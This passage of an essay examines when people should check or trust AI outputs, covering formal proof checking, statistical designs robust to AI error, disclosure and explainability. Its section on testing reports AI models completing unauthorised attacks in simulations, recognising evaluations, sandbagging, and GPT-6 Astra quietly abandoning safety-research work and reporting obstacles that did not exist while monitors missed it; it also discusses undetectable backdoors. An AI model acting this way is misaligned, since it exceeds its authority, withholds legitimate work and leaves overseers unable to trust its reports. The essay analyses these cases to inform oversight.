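Doctors can also waste good advice without openly rejecting it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians in the trial scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. It isn't clear whether the physicians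 who had the model dismissed its answers or asked it the wrong questions.

The rule can take account of this. Let *f* be the share of correct answers that the checker wrongly overturns, and suppose that each of these mistakes also costs *L*. Checking then pays when

*c* < *d* × *p* × *L* − *f* × (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If the machine errs 2% of the time and the checker catches 70% of its errors, checking does more harm than good once the checker overturns more than one in 70 correct answers, even if the check is free. If the machine errs 20% of the time, that limit rises to about one in six. So the more accurate the machine, the better its checker has to be. Hatherley's claim that doctors should defer to a more accurate system is strongest where doctors overrule it freely, and weaker where they refer disagreements to a colleague before acting on them.

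### Why less trust does not mean better decisions

People in these experiments sometimes accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) and sometimes rejected correct advice (under-reliance). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. They reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that measuring people's trust in a system doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. A person may trust a system highly just because it agrees with her.

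Suppose a warning makes someone reject, at random, one in ten answers from a system that is right 98% of the time. For every wrong answer they avoid, they reject 49 right ones on average. To test whether an intervention does better, researchers often ask participants for their own answer, show them the machine's, and let them change their minds. They count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Making people more suspicious tends to raise the second figure and lower the first, whereas better judgement would raise at least one without lowering the other.

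Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults warnings about using language models for health questions. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. Four other groups worked through cards that described particular risks with examples, and some cards also explained how the risks arise. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the first group and 2.73 in the others. Confidence in deciding when to use a language model did not improve: it was 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. A drop in confidence might even be healthy in someone who had been overconfident. The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the cards would have led anyone to reject a wrong answer or a right one.

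People may also keep using a machine they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who compared explanations of electrical engineering by people and by AI. The students trusted their teaching assistants more, but avoided asking them for fear of looking stupid. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it when stuck at two in the morning. The interviews show how this can happen, though eight students are too few to show how common it is. Telling such students that AI makes mistakes would be pointless, because they already know. A way to ask teaching assistants questions anonymously would probably help them more.

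In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers for 936 examples of using AI in their work. People who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. General trust in AI didn't predict critical thinking either way, as Akgun and Toker (2026) point out in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*. These findings rely on self-reports and don't establish causation.

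Lee and colleagues are concerned that people think less critically in routine, low-stakes tasks. Under the accountant's rule, they often should, since a $50 expense claim is hardly worth checking. Lee and colleagues take a better reason for concern from earlier research on automation, which is that people who leave routine work to a machine lose the practice they need to handle the exceptions. If so, skipping checks that aren't worth making today could lower *d* for the checks that matter later.

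Some interventions do help people tell correct machine answers from incorrect ones. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they can accept the machine's answer, for instance by delaying the answer. But 20 of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, so it is uncertain how well these methods would work for radiologists or lawyers.

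### Where a zero-trust rule pays

The table gives the most that a check is worth if it catches 70% of errors and overturns no correct answers.

| Chance of a serious error | Error costs $50 | Error costs $5,000 | Error costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.50 | $350 | $35,000 |
| 2% | $0.70 | $70 | $7,000 |
| 0.1% | $0.035 | $3.50 | $350 |

Suppose checking an answer takes a person ten minutes and costs $10. If an error would cost $500,000, checking every answer is worth the cost at any of these error rates. If an error would cost $5,000, checking every answer is worth it when the machine errs 2% of the time, but not when it errs 0.1% of the time. If an error would cost $50, this check isn't worth it even when one answer in ten is wrong. These conclusions hold even if the person catches only 43% of errors, as the doctors in the primary care simulation did.

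An automatic check, by contrast, may cost a fraction of a cent. A payment system's check that a supplier's bank account is on file is worth making in every cell of the table. The zero-trust rule for permissions is much easier to justify than the rule for belief, because software can enforce most limits on what a machine may do, while finding out whether its report is true often takes a person.

The rule also supports strict checking of a new system, or one its maker has just changed, since nobody yet knows its error rate. Its users should assume the highest rate consistent with the evidence and check accordingly. As the record grows, they can move to random checks, except where a single error would be disastrous.

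Using a machine is pointless if checking everything it does means repeating the work. A manager who reads a 300-page report to verify an AI system's summary of it has saved no time. If a mistake in the summary would do serious harm, she should read the report and do without the summary. Otherwise she can check a few randomly chosen claims against the report and accept the rest.

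## Verification: what can be checked and what must still be taken on trust

Zero trust is easiest to practise on work that is much quicker to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm within a minute that each row, column and box contains every digit once, regardless of who filled it in or whether they guessed. A manager given a summary of a 300-page report, however, can't verify it without doing most of the work again.

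People can check an output, a system or the process that made the system. An accountant who reviews one tax return prepared by software is checking an output. If she tests the software on a thousand past returns, she is checking the system, and if she asks how its developer trained it, she is checking the process. One correct return is weak evidence that the next will be correct, and software with a good test record can still make a mistake on the return she is reviewing.

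### A proof that nobody had to read

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the table has *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below them, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 13 rows, each has more than six billion terms, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, but mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant. The theorem is that the permanent has no such shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

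Anthropic's internal Claude model wrote a paper of about 70 pages and, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, about 73,000 lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof of this theorem must define a circuit (a fixed plan of additions and multiplications), its size and the permanent, state the theorem in those terms, and then give the argument. Lean expands the argument into elementary steps, and a small part of the software, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones and a few axioms. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is faulty. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof also passed three independently written checkers.

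No mathematician had gone through the argument when Anthropic released it, and nobody needed to do so to find out whether it was valid. The kernel would have given the same result if Claude had found the proof by luck, or even if it had been trying to fool its readers.

The kernel is itself part of the trusted base, and Lean, like other software, has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to appear in two of them. The kernel's reliability matters most for proofs that no human could read. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026, and his proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The day after he announced it, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through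 the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

The trusted base also includes the axioms. Most Lean proofs use the same three, which few mathematicians dispute. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so an author who added the conclusion as an extra axiom would be easy to catch. The computer could also malfunction, though a chance fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong result on several machines.

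The biggest gap is between the formal statement and what people take it to mean. Suppose a mistake in the definition of a small circuit meant that no circuit counted as small. "No small circuit computes the permanent" would then be true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but the proof would teach us nothing about the permanent. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which NDTV cites, that Lean does not establish that the formal statements capture everything in the paper. A mathematician has to judge that by reading the definitions, which takes knowledge of the subject but much less time than reading 73,000 lines. OpenAI's proof came out about six hours after Anthropic's and takes a different approach, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, so mathematicians can compare the first formal statement with a second.

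### Hard to find, easy to confirm

Lean only works for claims that people can state in its language, but some claims outside it are also much easier to confirm than to discover. In the late 1990s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied five numbers, called seeds, for the elliptic curves that now help to secure much of the web. It never explained where they came from, and some people suspected that it had searched for seeds that would produce curves only it could break. Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, recalled making them from a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", but he could never find the exact wording again.

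In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the inputs used to generate the seeds. He told entrants they could find them however they liked, including by guessing, tracking down NSA employees or digging up an old backup. The method didn't matter to him because he could test any answer by checking whether it produced the seeds.

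In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the answer in less than half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how the model set aside the joke sentence and wrote a program that compared the seeds with 34 possible combinations of 1990s random number generators. In several seeds, certain bits were always zero, which is typical of a common generator called lrand48. The model then worked backwards to the number that had started the generator, which was the time on the computer's clock.

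Confirming this takes very little skill. Anyone can start lrand48 with the published time, on 16 August 1997, generate 1,842 candidates and compare the last one with the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. All 160 bits match, according to news.at's *P-256 und die NSA*.

The match can't be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even 10,000 candidates for each second would give only about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers to try. A 160-bit number can take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values, so the chance that a random seed would be among those candidates is less than one in 10³⁶. Valsorda confirmed the result, and the $36,864 reward is going to charity.

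The check establishes where the numbers came from but not why the NSA kept them. Someone could have run the program at many different times until it produced a curve they liked. Valsorda had already doubted this in 2023, because the trick would work only if weak curves were so common that researchers outside the NSA would almost certainly have found them in 25 years. That is a good argument, but nobody can confirm it by running a program. Inc. Russia reports that the model also couldn't explain why the original program had skipped some suitable candidates.

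### Results that are checked but not understood

A computer can check a proof before anyone understands it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a theorem about how the chance of winning a quantum game falls when the players play many copies at once. He left a stronger version open, and OpenAI's AI has now proved it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct because it has a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but he expects to need some time to digest it.

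Other experts have done this work for OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with help from GPT-6 Astra and with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Moshkovitz then explained the proof in two whiteboard talks.

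STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because people can prove results without understanding them. The organisers complain in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. They fear talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. All listed authors must now be human and take responsibility for the submission, and each can submit at most five papers. An author must also explain the work in a 20- to 30-minute video. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, according to the *Author Video Instructions*.

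The rules are an experiment, and they don't show how many authors fail to understand their papers. The organisers were also worried about the number of submissions. The public list for 2027 has 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. But a conference that wanted only correct proofs would have little reason to require a video. Understanding also helps with verification, since someone who doesn't know the field can't judge whether a formal statement matches the intended claim.

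### Designs that stay valid when the AI is wrong

Most medical questions can't be settled by a formal proof that a kernel could check. But researchers can sometimes design a study so that an AI system's mistakes don't bias the conclusion. They then check the study's process rather than the AI's individual outputs.

Suppose a company tests a blood pressure drug on 1,000 people and randomly picks half of them to get a placebo. People's blood pressure varies for many reasons besides the drug, which makes the drug's effect harder to see. Before the random draw, an AI system uses each person's age, medical history and test results to predict what their blood pressure would be at the end of the trial without the drug. After the trial, statisticians fit a line that relates the actual results to the predictions, then compare how far above or below the line the two groups' results fall.

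If *r* is the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes, this reduces the variance of the estimated effect by about *r*²:

adjusted variance ≈ (1 − *r*²) × unadjusted variance.

At *r* = 0.5, the variance falls by 25%, so a trial with 750 people is about as precise as an unadjusted trial with 1,000. At *r* = 0.7, it falls by 49%, and about 510 people are enough. At *r* = 0, the fitted line is almost flat, so the adjustment has almost no effect on the estimate or its precision. Subtracting each person's prediction from their result would be riskier, because a poor model would add noise.

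Even a very bad model doesn't bias the trial towards the drug. It makes its predictions before anyone knows who will get the drug, so apart from chance its errors affect both groups equally. If it predicts blood pressure ten points too high for everybody, the difference between the groups stays the same. The company would lose this protection if it used the predictions in place of a placebo group, because the same error would make a useless drug look as if it lowered blood pressure by ten points.

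In 2022 the European Medicines Agency issued a favourable opinion on a version of this method, called PROCOVA, for trials that measure a continuous outcome such as blood pressure. A regulator can accept such a method without vouching for the AI model's accuracy, as long as the company finalises the model in advance.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a related method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its 10,000 discharge notes mention a fall, and an AI system flags 30% of them. Nurses then read 400 notes chosen at random and find falls in 26%, while the AI flagged 32% of the same notes. The AI's figure is about six points too high, so the hospital corrects its estimate from 30% to 24%.

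If the AI and the nurses disagree about one note in ten, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about three points. Without the AI, the margin would be more than four points, and the nurses would have to read nearly twice as many notes to match the corrected estimate. If the AI flagged notes at random, the margin would grow to about six points, but the resulting range would still contain the true figure as often as it should. Later versions of the method give a bad model less weight, so the hospital's margin would be about the same as with the nurses alone.

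The hospital has to trust the nurses' reading and the random choice of notes, but not the AI. However, it learns only about the average, so it still can't tell from the AI's flag whether a particular patient fell, just as the drug trial doesn't show whether the AI's forecast for any one patient was right.

### Testing the system itself

Someone who acts on a system's individual outputs needs to know how it usually behaves. Tests can give strong evidence that a system is capable of behaving badly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did this much less often when the institute told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.

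An outside audit like this can compare models and show which instructions help. But the percentages apply only to those tasks and instructions, so a firm can't infer from them how often the same model would exceed its authority while running payroll.

Good test results are harder to interpret than bad ones, because the system may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. AI models can also recognise tests. Inc. Russia reports that the model that traced the NSA's seeds briefly raised the possibility that it was in a simulation. In documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

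A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it. But if a well-behaved model and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would both pass a safety test 99% of the time, a pass doesn't help tell them apart. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes a similar objection to OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra, arguing that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of the published tests.

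A model can also hide its abilities by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

There is some evidence that developers can train sandbagging away. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes an experiment in which one team trained a model to give plausible wrong answers on command, up to 90% of the time. Another team tried to recover its real ability in mathematics, science and programming, using much weaker AI models as supervisors and ten verified answers. Rewarding answers that the weak supervisors approved of usually failed, because the model learned to give convincing answers instead of correct ones. When the team first trained the model to imitate the supervisors'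 own answers and then added the rewards, it recovered 88% to 99% of the model's performance. That is encouraging, but these questions had right answers, and researchers often have no answer key for new work.

### Work that a model quietly left undone

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on safety research. A project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the sessions where it occurred, as Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

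To measure the problem, OpenAI made pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the capabilities version and 10% in the safety version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

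OpenAI then removed the runs in which the model had given some sign of reluctance, to see how much of the gap remained.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the model's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Open refusals and stated decisions therefore explain only a small part of the gap. Most of the lost work came from runs where the model expressed some doubt but carried on, and a monitor that looks for a plan to withhold help would miss these. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. Excessive caution is the simplest explanation, and the gap grew by half when the model was told to be careful.

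Comparing safety with capabilities revealed the gap, in the same way that researchers detect discrimination by sending employers identical CVs under different names. Checking the outputs one at a time would probably not have revealed it, since a half-finished coding task looks much like a difficult one. The comparison also required no theory of the model's motives. But OpenAI built the test only after its staff became suspicious, and a tester who had not thought of this comparison would have missed the gap.

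OpenAI also looked for the cause in its training process. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that score well. In some tests, one of the automatic graders had scored quiet underperformance above both an open refusal and finished work, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the gap. If a developer with access to the training data, the graders and the model can't explain such a fault, an outside inspector is unlikely to do better.

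### AI systems as checkers

As AI systems do more work than people have time to check, developers may want other AI systems to check it. One way to test whether a model can do this is to show it pairs of research proposals and ask which is better. Suppose it makes the same choice as a panel of experts in 60 pairs out of 100, while other experts agree with the panel in 75.

That score would be less impressive than it looks. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would do at least as well about one time in 35, and a developer who tried ten models that were all guessing would have about a one in four chance of seeing at least one score that good. The panel's judgments are also an imprecise standard, since other experts agree with them only three-quarters of the time.

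AI checkers are more useful when people can easily confirm their findings. If a model points to the line where a proof breaks down, the reader can check that line. A bare rating of seven out of ten for a proposal has to be taken on trust, which makes the checker part of the trusted base. STOC's rules allow reviewers to use AI to help validate papers, but not to replace their own judgement.

### What every check takes for granted

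In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the programmer Ken Thompson showed that a program can be compromised even when its source code looks sound. Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into instructions for the computer. Thompson described a doctored compiler that adds a secret entrance whenever it translates a login program, and copies this behavior into any new compiler it translates. The culprit can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong.

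An inspector could examine the compiler's machine code, but would need other software to display it, and an attacker may have altered that software too. Programmers can make such an attack much harder by using a second compiler from an unrelated source and comparing the results, because the attacker would then have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Mathematicians get the same benefit from checking a proof with several independently written kernels.

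*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. In some kinds of model, even an inspector with full access to the model's inner workings can't find it. The proof isn't evidence that any company has done this, but people who only test a finished model can't rule it out. They have to trust the people who trained the model, or someone who watched them do it.

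Nobody can practise zero trust literally if every check depends on something that nobody is checking at the time. Coliva's point about hinges applies to engineers as much as to pupils with textbooks. An advocate of zero trust can ask at most for a small, well-examined trusted base.

It is fair to call "zero trust" a misleading name for careful trust, but the policy still rules things out. Under it, a mathematician should rely on a kernel that experts can read and rewrite instead of on a language model's assurance that its proof is sound. The policy also requires people to know what is in their trusted base, because a small base that nobody has examined isn't much better than a large one. The NSA's seeds were only five numbers, a tiny part of the web's security, but for more than 25 years nobody outside the agency could say where they came from.

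The minimum that must be taken on trust depends on the claim. To accept a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a reader would have to trust the proof checker's kernel, some axioms, some hardware and a few definitions. To accept a museum's posted opening hours, a reader has to trust, among others, the staff who put up the notice.

### Who owes the checking

Suppose the leader of a safety team uses GPT-6 Astra to try out a method for catching deceptive models. The model skips part of the work without disclosing it, and the leader reports that the method doesn't work. Better testing might have prevented the mistake, but the three views of trust differ on who should have done that testing.

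On the persons-only view, the model has broken no promise and can't answer for the report, so the people who use the model must answer for it. The leader put her name to the result, as STOC's authors do, and owes her readers whatever checks the stakes justify. That may be a lot to ask of her, since each session looked like an honest attempt at a hard task.

Someone who holds the artefact-trust view will first ask what the model is reliable at. On Simion and Kelp's account, it could be trustworthy for ordinary coding but untrustworthy for safety research. A team that gives it a new kind of work should test it on that work, for instance by repeating a few tasks with another model. If the results are good, the team can stop questioning each output until OpenAI changes the model.

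The makers view puts most of the burden on OpenAI, which trained the model and is the only party that can investigate how it was trained. If Goldberg is right about what users may expect of makers, the team leader was entitled to assume that OpenAI had looked for faults of this kind and would tell her about any it found. The backdoor theorem strengthens this view because it describes faults that no user could discover by testing. But since the team can't test for such faults, OpenAI's own word becomes part of its trusted base, unless an independent party has been allowed to check how the company trains its models.

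## Transparency: what a system and its makers must disclose

People who can't test a system thoroughly have to rely on what others disclose about it. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) discusses one such case, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone phones to report that a child may be in danger, this program combines hundreds of facts about the family into a score out of 20 that predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with the family in the long run. Above a certain score, the service has to investigate. Below it, the screener who handles the call decides whether to investigate, using the score as one of several considerations.

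### Five kinds of disclosure

The screener could ask for at least five different things, and people call all of them transparency.

| Disclosure | What she would learn | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| That a machine is involved | A program produced the score, not a colleague | Whether the program is any good |
| Documentation of data and tests | Which records the developers used, and how often the tool was wrong | Whether it is wrong about this family |
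| An explanation of this score | Which facts raised or lowered it | Whether those facts really indicate danger |
| Access to the model | The code and the weight it gives each fact | Anything she lacks the training to see |
| A truthful account of the work | For example, that the tool couldn't open the hospital's records | Whether the records it did open were accurate |

A company can provide any of these without the others. It might publish a whole model but not disclose the training data, and a chatbot that says it is a machine can still misreport its work.

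Access to the model also comes in several forms. Kathleen Creel, cited in Durán and Pozzi's *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), distinguishes knowing how an algorithm works overall, how the code implements it, and what happened on a particular run. The screening tool is fairly easy to inspect because it uses logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. An inspector with complete access to a large neural network may still be unable to follow how it works.

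### The tool that disappears

Philosophers of technology also use "transparent" in almost the opposite sense, to describe a tool that its user barely notices while using it. An experienced carpenter's attention is on the nail, not the hammer, and a blind person with a cane feels the pavement. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues call this phenomenological transparency in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. They add informational transparency, which is how easily a reader understands what a tool produces.

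By 2023 ChatGPT had a plain interface and wrote clear sentences, but OpenAI hadn't published exactly what data it had trained the model on. Heersmink and colleagues argue that a smooth conversation encourages trust, and that the flow breaks only when the user notices a mistake. When one of them asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, it answered 1815. Anyone can understand that answer, but only a reader who knows roughly when Leonardo lived will notice that it's wrong.

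That model is long out of date, but better models may make this problem worse, because users will see fewer obvious mistakes that interrupt them. Designers also try to make tools smooth to use, and Donald Norman advised them to make a tool feel like a natural extension of the person using it. But a disclosure works only if it makes the user look at the tool, at least for a moment.

### Whether disclosure supports trust or replaces it

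Onora O'Neill has long doubted that openness builds trust, though governments often assume it does. In 2024, for example, the Australian government noted that public trust in AI was low and recommended that its own use of AI be explainable to the public. In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research* (2004), O'Neill asked whether duties of transparency are only duties to release information, which overlook the need for genuine communication. A British Academy publication likewise says that published material is often not "accessible, intelligible, or assessable" to people with little time or knowledge. A screener who can't program would gain nothing from even the tool's complete source code.

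Disclosure can also change what people write. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* quotes O'Neill's warning that people who expect publication "may massage the truth", such as employers who write bland, uninformative references. An AI company that has to publish every failed test has a reason to run fewer tests, or easier ones.

Even a reader who understands a disclosure may be unable to act on it. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, in *Trustworthy humans and machines*, argue that transparency gives people little control over those with much more power. A family under investigation could read everything about the screening tool and still have no other child welfare service to turn to. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo therefore put more weight on whether the people who run such systems are competent, honest and benevolent.

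These objections apply to publishing information without making sure anyone can use it, but not to giving it to someone who can. A statistician working for the county, for example, could learn a lot from code that the screener can't understand.

Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, claims that trust, understood as not questioning, actively resists transparency. That seems right while the system is in use, since a doctor who studies an explanation of every diagnosis is still questioning the system. But she might study the explanations for the first hundred patients and then stop questioning it. Similarly, Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trust as using a system without monitoring it, and ask how explanations help to justify doing so. Truong, Puranam and Testlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue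 instead that explanation sometimes fails even in ideal conditions, so trust may have to come before explanation.

### Whether trust needs an explanation

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the answer depends on the kind of trust. If you trust a friend to look after your cat, you may expect her to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation, so you need some understanding of why she acts as she does. But Baron thinks trusting present AI systems this way is a mistake, because they have no goodwill to understand. Trust in Nguyen's sense suits them and requires only a good record.

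In Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes, and over time she discovers that she likes nearly all of them. She can reasonably rely on the device even if nobody could ever explain how it works. Ning Fan objected that an opaque system cannot be an object of trust, and Robertson has defended Baron.

The example is convincing for recipes because the owner tastes every result, but the screener gets much worse feedback. If she doesn't investigate and a child comes to harm, she may never find out, so her record is poorest where mistakes matter most. An explanation can help her even without a record. Screeners complain that the tool raises its score as allegations accumulate, even though parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly. A screener who can see that the number of calls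 raised the score can give that score less weight.

Computational reliabilism, which bases belief on tested reliability, is a more general argument for doing without explanations. Durán and Formanek developed it in *Grounds for trust* (2019) for computer simulations, which often have too many steps for anyone to follow. Durán and Pozzi list three sources of evidence that an AI system is reliable: its technical performance, the scientific knowledge that went into it, and other experts' scrutiny of its results.

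They illustrate the last of these with a system from the company BenevolentAI that proposed the drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about giving it to them. The critics could raise this concern without looking inside the system because they knew about the drug.

Durán and Pozzi also admit two weaknesses. A system that is right nearly all the time still counts as reliable after it tells a cancer patient that she is healthy. And researchers may have only a few indicators of reliability and give them too much weight. Koskinen instead objects that relying on a process nobody understands leaves scientists without a responsible person to trust. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that developers can be responsible for opaque systems, and that science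 without AI also draws conclusions that may be wrong.

### Who explains the explanation

Explanations can be unreliable too, because they often come from a second program. Durán and Pozzi describe one that estimates how much each input influenced a result. A model had classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. The second program attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, not to his ethnicity or country of origin.

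That is reassuring only if the second program is accurate. It may contain mistakes, or a bank may have chosen it because it makes the bank look good. A third program could check the second, but then somebody would have to check the third.

This regress is less serious than it looks, because such an explanation implies predictions. If marital status mattered and country of origin didn't, changing "never married" to "married" should affect the model's results for such people, while changing the country should not. Anyone who can run the model can test these predictions without trusting the program that produced the explanation.

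Such a test shows what a model responds to, but not whether it should. Durán and Pozzi mention a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of 95%. They point out that explaining how it classified a face wouldn't give anyone a reason to believe the result. But the explanation would give a judge who might otherwise be impressed by the accuracy an excellent reason to reject the result, since the curve of a person's mouth is not evidence of a crime.

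### A second score

Dorsch and Deroy think that communicating reliability is enough, and that building machines with moral sensitivity wouldn't help the screener. Even a perfectly moral colleague could misjudge the risk to a child. They suggest the tool should show a second score for how reliable its risk score is. A risk score of 18 would mean much more with 80% confidence than with 20%.

The difficulty is in finding the right number. One measure they recommend is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that really are dangerous, with recall, the share of dangerous cases that the tool flags:

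F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a tool flags 100 calls, of which 80 are dangerous, and misses another 40 dangerous ones. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 67% and its F1 score is 0.73. The F1 score describes the tool's performance on the whole set of calls. It is the same for all 100 flagged calls, so it can't help the screener find the 20 false alarms. Dorsch and Deroy wrongly describe F1 as a measure of the system's confidence in a particular classification.

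They also mention the probabilities that methods such as logistic regression produce for each case. These are closer to what the screener needs, provided that, for example, about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out as predicted. In a 2020 experiment that Dorsch and Deroy cite, Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on a model, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. According to an account of Dorsch's later research from the Czech Technical University, stated confidence can lead people to rely on AI too much unless it comes with other kinds of explanation.

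Dorsch and Deroy had already recommended one such addition. The tool could report that its confidence in a score of 18 would fall to 20% if a parent had no recent drug charges. The screener could then check whether the charges were real.

### Control without explanation

Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger would stop demanding explanations. People often can't explain their own decisions, so employers and courts judge whether the decisions are acceptable and correct them if they aren't. Kieseberg and colleagues propose treating machines the same way, an approach they call "Controllable AI". Operators must be able to detect when a system strays too far from its expected behaviour, and then recalibrate it or shut it down. Kieseberg and colleagues compare this to digestion, which science doesn't fully understand, although everyone notices when it goes badly wrong.

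They suggest using a simple model to set limits on plausible answers and keeping a non-AI method as a backup. The county might compare each score with a basic checklist and send cases with large differences to a supervisor. Like the zero-trust rule for permissions, this approach assumes that the system will fail and doesn't depend on anything the system reports about itself.

Monitoring works best for failures that stand out. People notice food poisoning because it makes them ill, but a tool can mistakenly give a child in danger a risk score of 6 without anyone noticing. If the tool has always overrated the danger in poor families, a monitor that checks for unusual behaviour will not detect the bias. An explanation of a score that mentioned the family's welfare payments might reveal it.

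### What explanations do to the people who read them

Explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people judged whether reviews of beer and books were favourable and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and the combined performance of people and AI did not improve (summarised in Lumbroso, 2026, *Cybernetic and Epistemic*).

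Suppose a system answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and explanations raise the share of its answers that people accept by ten percentage points, for right and wrong answers alike. People then accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. The explanations might raise their scores, as an instruction to accept more answers would, without making them better at telling which answers are wrong.

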